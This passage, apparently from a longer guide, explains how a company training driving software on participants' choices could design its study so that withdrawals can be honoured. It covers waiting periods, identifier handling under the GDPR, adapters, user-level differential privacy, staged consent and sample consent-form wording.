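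## Designing a study so that withdrawal can be honoured

What the driving company can do about P's letter depends largely on choices it made before recruiting anyone. It could have made withdrawal much easier to honour, though every measure takes time or reduces accuracy or privacy.

### Waiting before training

The simplest measure is to leave a gap between collecting the data and training on it. If the company finishes recording in January and starts training in April, it can honour any withdrawal before April by deleting the driver's entries and any backups of them, without having to retrain a model.

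The waiting period ends as soon as anyone learns from the data, whether by fitting a trial model or by studying the log to choose training settings. The company should therefore lock the log until the date it has given participants, and check the list of withdrawals again on the day it assembles the training set.

Extending the wait helps less and less if most people who change their minds do so early. Suppose eight drivers withdraw in the first month and the number halves every month, making about 16 in all. A two-month wait would cover 12 of them, and a third month would add only two more. Each extra month also delays the product and leaves the full log exposed to theft for longer.

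A waiting period also doesn't help people whose reason for leaving arises after it ends. If the company signs a military contract three years after the study, the model will have been trained long before drivers can object to the contract. The company can reduce this problem by sending each driver a copy of their recorded choices and a list of planned uses during the waiting period, so that anyone who dislikes the plans can withdraw while it is still easy.

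### Keeping or discarding identifiers

To delete a participant's records, the company has to find them. But the names or codes that let it find them also let a thief or a curious employee look the participant up.

| What the company keeps | How it finds P's records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Names next to the records | Searches for P's name | Anyone who sees the log can read P's choices |
| Codes, with the key stored elsewhere | Looks up P's code in the key | Someone has to guard the key |
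| Codes that only the participants hold | Asks P for the code | P may lose it |
| No names or codes | Asks P for details that match an entry | It may never find them |

Article 11 of the GDPR covers data that is still about people but that the controller can't link to them. A controller whose purpose doesn't require identifying anyone need not keep or collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it can't identify the person, it must tell them so where possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, don't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The right to withdraw consent is in Article 7(3), so P could still withdraw, but the company might not know which records to stop using.

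According to CNIL, the additional information can take any form, including a picture or a username. In the driving study, P could give the dates and places of a few drives. The company could use these details only to handle the request, and could ask for proof of identity only if it had reasonable doubts about who P was. CNIL recommends telling people in advance which details would help.

If the company discards identifiers, it also can't retrain the model without P's 100 choices, because it doesn't know which ones they are. CNIL accepts this, and doesn't require a controller that can't identify anyone to keep its training data just to handle later requests.

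The driving company would struggle to rely on Article 11 if it had only deleted the names, because a log of times and places probably shows where P lives. The company would have to blur the places too, which might remove details of the crossings that it needs for training.

Codes that only the participants hold are a reasonable compromise. Each driver receives a long random code, and the company files the records under a digital fingerprint of it. P can withdraw by sending the code, but nobody can work out the code from the fingerprint. A fingerprint of P's name would protect P much less, since anyone could calculate the fingerprints of likely names and look for a match.

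### Keeping contributions separate

The company could take sharding to its limit and give each of the 1,000 drivers a separate model. When P withdrew, it would delete P's model and average the other 999, with no retraining. This works perfectly for a single rate, because the average of the drivers' rates is the overall rate. But a neural network can't learn much about driving from 100 choices, and each model would hold one person's data.

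Shrishak mentions a less extreme option, which is to put the data that people are most likely to withdraw in the same shard. If the company had put the data from its 100 rural drivers in two of its 20 shards, and 50 of those drivers withdrew, at most two shards would be affected, instead of about 18 with random assignment. But the company would have to predict who will withdraw, and the two rural models could lose half their data at once.

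#### Deletable adapters

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a chatbot design from Microsoft AI that keeps everything it learns about a user in one folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes. The folder contains a personal adapter (a small add-on trained while the main model stays fixed), a list of subjects the user tends to ask about, and numbers that shift the style of the answers. All users share a base model and four adapters for subjects such as programming, none of which is trained on their data. To remove a user, the operator deletes that user's folder.

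Before deleting the folder, the operator runs the chatbot without it and compares the words in its answers with those of a version that was never personalised. In tests on two language models, 81.9% and 89.2% of these comparisons passed. Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to the randomness of generated text. The pass rate depends heavily on how much random variation the test allows. Halving the allowed variation cut the pass rates to 24% and 17%, and increasing it by half raised them to 97% and 99%. The design itself is better evidence of deletion than this test, provided that nobody has copied the folder or let personal data into the shared parts.

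The researchers used only four invented users, each with a different speciality, so the tests are little guide to how well the design would serve real people. They deliberately kept the personal adapters small, which limits how closely the chatbot can adapt to anyone. A thief could also get a compact record of a person's behaviour by stealing just one folder. When the operator replaces the base model, it has to remake every personal adapter, so it must either keep the users' preference data or collect it again.

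This design would suit a car that adapts to its owner. It is less useful for a braking policy that serves everyone, because the company wants the shared part of the model to learn from the drivers. The company could still put the hand-control value in a separate adapter. When P withdrew, it would delete that adapter and train a new one on the other nine drivers. The rest of the model could stay as it was, provided it had never been trained on P's data. The company would have to design the model this way from the start, because adding an adapter later doesn't remove P's influence from the underlying weights.

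### Expiry dates

The company can also give every version of its software a date after which nobody may use it. If it starts a new training run every ten weeks, and training and testing take two weeks, a person whose withdrawal letter arrives just after a run starts will wait twelve weeks for a version trained without their data. That is within the three months the GDPR allows when a controller has grounds for an extension.

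Retraining more often takes more compute. One of the experiments described earlier used 1,536 GPU-hours per policy, and at that rate a run every ten weeks would take about 8,000 GPU-hours a year. The company also has to keep the remaining drivers' data for as long as it plans to retrain.

Brakes can't stop working on their expiry date, so the company needs an approved replacement ready and a safe fallback for cars that miss the update. Its contracts with carmakers should set the same expiry date for the versions they adapt. CNIL suggests announcing updates publicly so that people who made requests can see how far the company has complied. It also suggests encouraging anyone with an older version to delete or replace it.

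### Limiting each participant's effect in advance

With differential privacy, the company limits P's influence before it knows whether P will withdraw. In neural networks this usually means clipping, which caps how hard anyone's data can push the weights, and adding random noise. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, describe a version that treats each person as a unit. At every training step, the developers:

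1. choose a random batch of participants
2. calculate the gradient for several of each participant's records and average the results, giving one gradient per person
3. shorten any person's gradient that is longer than a fixed length C
4. average the gradients across the batch and add noise in proportion to C
5. update the weights.

The more common version clips each record separately, which protects P much less. Each of P's 100 records can shift the weights by up to C, and noise that hides one such shift may not hide 100 in the same direction. An ε of 1 per record can add up to an ε of 100 for P. Protection would also vary with the number of records each person contributed. In the Enron emails, which Chua and colleagues also used, half the senders had written two emails or fewer, but one had written 5,049.

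Even before anyone adds noise, clipping can make a model learn less from unusual people. In the simple model used earlier to explain the Newton step, P's gradient is 0.50. If C is 0.2 and no other driver's gradient exceeds it, clipping reduces P's gradient to 0.2, and training settles at a hand-control rate of about 73.3% instead of 70%. P's data would then lower the rate by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. This reduced influence is part of how clipping protects unusual people, but it is a drawback if P knows something about hand controls that the other nine drivers don't.

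#### Results for language models and preferences

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the Enron emails. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) protect the choices a person makes between two responses, but treat the prompts and responses as public. One simple way to protect choices is to reverse some of them at random. With an ε of 1 and one choice per person, the company would record the true choice 73% of the time. If P's 100 choices have to share the same ε, the figure falls to 50.25%, barely above chance.

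Zhang and colleagues instead average each person's gradients, check that most people's averages are close together, and remove outliers. They can then add less noise. They tested this on summarisation with 1,800 simulated users, who each contributed 50 comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add noise only when training the reward model. Anything developers derive from that model keeps the same privacy guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the private data. The guarantee's ε covers a whole record, including the prompt, but only one record at a time.

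| Work | What ε covers | Result at a low ε | Result at a higher ε | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | All of one sender's emails | Perplexity 33.36 at ε = 1 | 28.32 at ε = 8 | 18.64 without the privacy steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one person's choices | Preferred 39% of the time at ε = 3 | 63% at ε = 8 | 50% would match the model before preference training |
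| Cho and Sun | One record | Picked the preferred response 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 | 59.7% at ε = 2 | Guessing scores 50% |

Protecting all of a person's data considerably reduced the quality of the summaries in these tests. At an ε of 3, preference training with Zhang and colleagues' method produced worse summaries than no preference training. It improved them at an ε of 8, but the formal guarantee at that level is weak, because it allows some results to be about 3,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

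Cho and Sun's results look better partly because they protect less. An ε of 0.5 per record could add up to 50 for P, which promises almost nothing. Their figures also compare private methods with one another, so they don't show how much accuracy the noise cost. (The rival methods scored 52–53%, on a slightly different measure.)

Their theory does help show when a study is big enough. For a simple linear reward model, the error has an ordinary part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, and a privacy part that shrinks in proportion to 1/(n²ε²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the ratio of the privacy part to the ordinary part is 1/(nε²). To give each driver an ε of 1, the company would set ε to 0.01 per choice. The privacy part would then be about a tenth of the ordinary part with all 100,000 choices, but ten times as large as the ordinary part with only the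 1,000 choices from hand-control drivers.

Removing outliers is risky here. Zhang and colleagues' method always drops a person from a training step if fewer than half the people in the batch have gradients similar to theirs, which could easily happen to P. The method might also fail to reduce the noise, since it helps only when people's gradients are alike. Chua and colleagues tested the same idea on emails and book summaries and found that the gradients for different people or books would have had to be roughly ten times closer together for it to help. The company should find out how similar its participants' gradients are before choosing this method.

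The driving company could follow Cho and Sun's approach by adding noise to the value model and then training the brakes on simulated crossings. If it built those crossings from P's log, it would be using the private data again and would lose the guarantee for the brakes. The company also has to add up ε across training runs. Five runs a year with an ε of 1 each could total 5 for someone who stays in the study. Frequent retraining therefore helps people who leave but weakens the protection of those who stay.

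### Asking for consent in stages

To use dynamic consent, described earlier, the company has to divide the study into stages, which could be collection, training, release and reuse.

| Stage | What P can refuse | What the company must do if P refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Recording at crossings | Switch off the recorder |
| Training | Use of the choices in a value model | Leave P's records out of training |
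| Release | Giving the model to other companies | Train the released version without P |
| Reuse | A new purpose, such as military vehicles | Train the version for that purpose without P |

The last two refusals may require separate models. If P agrees to training but not to military use, the company can't adapt its existing brakes for an army, because P's data has already influenced them. The lineage record therefore has to keep the permissions attached to the data.

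It makes sense to ask drivers about each stage shortly before it begins, when the company can describe what it plans to do. Silence has to count as a refusal, since consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. Repeated requests can shrink a study quickly. If 80% of the remaining drivers agree at each of three later stages, only 512 of the original 1,000 are left, including perhaps five of the ten who use hand controls. The company also needs a way to contact drivers, which makes it harder to discard their identifiers.

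Release needs particular care because it is the hardest stage to reverse. CNIL recommends that anyone sharing a dataset log downloads where possible, identify each version, and use the licence to require recipients to apply later erasures.

### Two projects that collected people's values

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to train a chatbot on principles chosen by the public. In the project, 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that they wanted the chatbot's behaviour to reflect the public's values. Their summary of the instructions does not include how to leave the study, though participants may have seen more on their screens.

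The researchers turned the votes into a written list of principles and trained the chatbot on that list, which would make some withdrawals easy to handle. If somebody withdrew, the researchers could recalculate the list without that person's votes. If the list stayed the same, that person's votes would have had no effect on the chatbot through the list, and the chatbot would not need retraining.

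One vote can still matter near the cut-off. The researchers divided participants into two groups by opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. The lowest score that made the list was about 0.723. Suppose 60 of 70 voters in one group agree with a statement, and 59 of 70 in the other. With simple proportions, the statement scores 0.722 and just misses the list. If someone in the second group who disagreed withdraws, the score rises to 0.733, and the statement could displace another principle. A participant who wrote one of the chosen statements would have a more direct influence.

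Huang and colleagues also published anonymised data so that others could check and build on their work, but they can't take back the copies other people have downloaded.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links detailed profiles of 1,500 participants in 75 countries to their feedback on 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The abstract presents this link as useful for personalisation and for tracing where ratings came from, but doesn't describe terms for withdrawal. Such a link would help the publisher find one participant's ratings and delete them from the hosted dataset, but it would also make that participant easier to recognise in any remaining copy.

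In both projects, publication limits what a later withdrawal can achieve. Before they join, participants need to know when publication will happen, whether they can withdraw before then, and what the researchers will do about copies afterwards.

### Wording for a consent form

The right wording depends on what the company can do. These three versions are for the driving study, and a company would need to adapt them to its own legal basis and national law.

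#### Influence will be removed by a stated date

> You can withdraw at any time. We will delete your driving records within one month. If we have used them to train software, we will train replacements for that software, and for any software made from it, without your records. We will stop using the old versions within three months of your request.

Before promising to honour withdrawals, the company should rehearse one. It could add an invented driver to the log, train on the data, then remove that driver and time every step until the software in the cars has been replaced. It also needs a complete record tracing each participant's data to everything derived from it, starting weights that predate the participants' data, and contracts that require carmakers to install the update. If it has released the model for public download, it can't promise to replace every copy. After a real withdrawal,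 an audit of the retraining and a record of which software each car is running would be evidence that the company had honoured it.

#### Influence will be limited but not removed

> We limit how much any one person's records can affect our software. If you withdraw, we will delete your records and leave them out of later training, but we won't change software we have already trained. If someone tries to work out from our software who took part, using a method that wrongly picks out 1 in 100 people who didn't, that method could correctly pick out at most about 3 in 100 people who did.

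These numbers correspond to an ε of 1. The company can use them only if that ε covers all of a participant's records and every model it releases from the study. Someone independent should check the code that clips each person's contribution, the noise, and the calculation of ε, including any trial runs that influenced the final settings. The company must keep the exact noise secret, since anyone who had it could subtract it. A failed membership inference attack would be useful evidence for the limit but can't establish it.

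#### Influence cannot be removed after training starts

> We will start training on 1 April. If you withdraw before then, we will delete your records and no model will learn from them. If you withdraw later, we will still stop using your records and delete them, but we can't remove what our software has already learned from them. We will use that software until 31 March two years later. This doesn't affect your rights under data protection law, including your right to complain to a regulator.

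The company needs access logs to show that nobody trained on the data before 1 April, and a reliable way to retire the software on the final date. It also must justify writing "can't". If it could retrain but considers the cost too high, it should write "won't" and explain why.

Even with a participant's signature on the consent form, the company needs one of two things to keep the model: test results that support treating it as anonymous, or a legal ground for keeping any personal data in it. If the company has neither, the participant can demand erasure whatever the form says.
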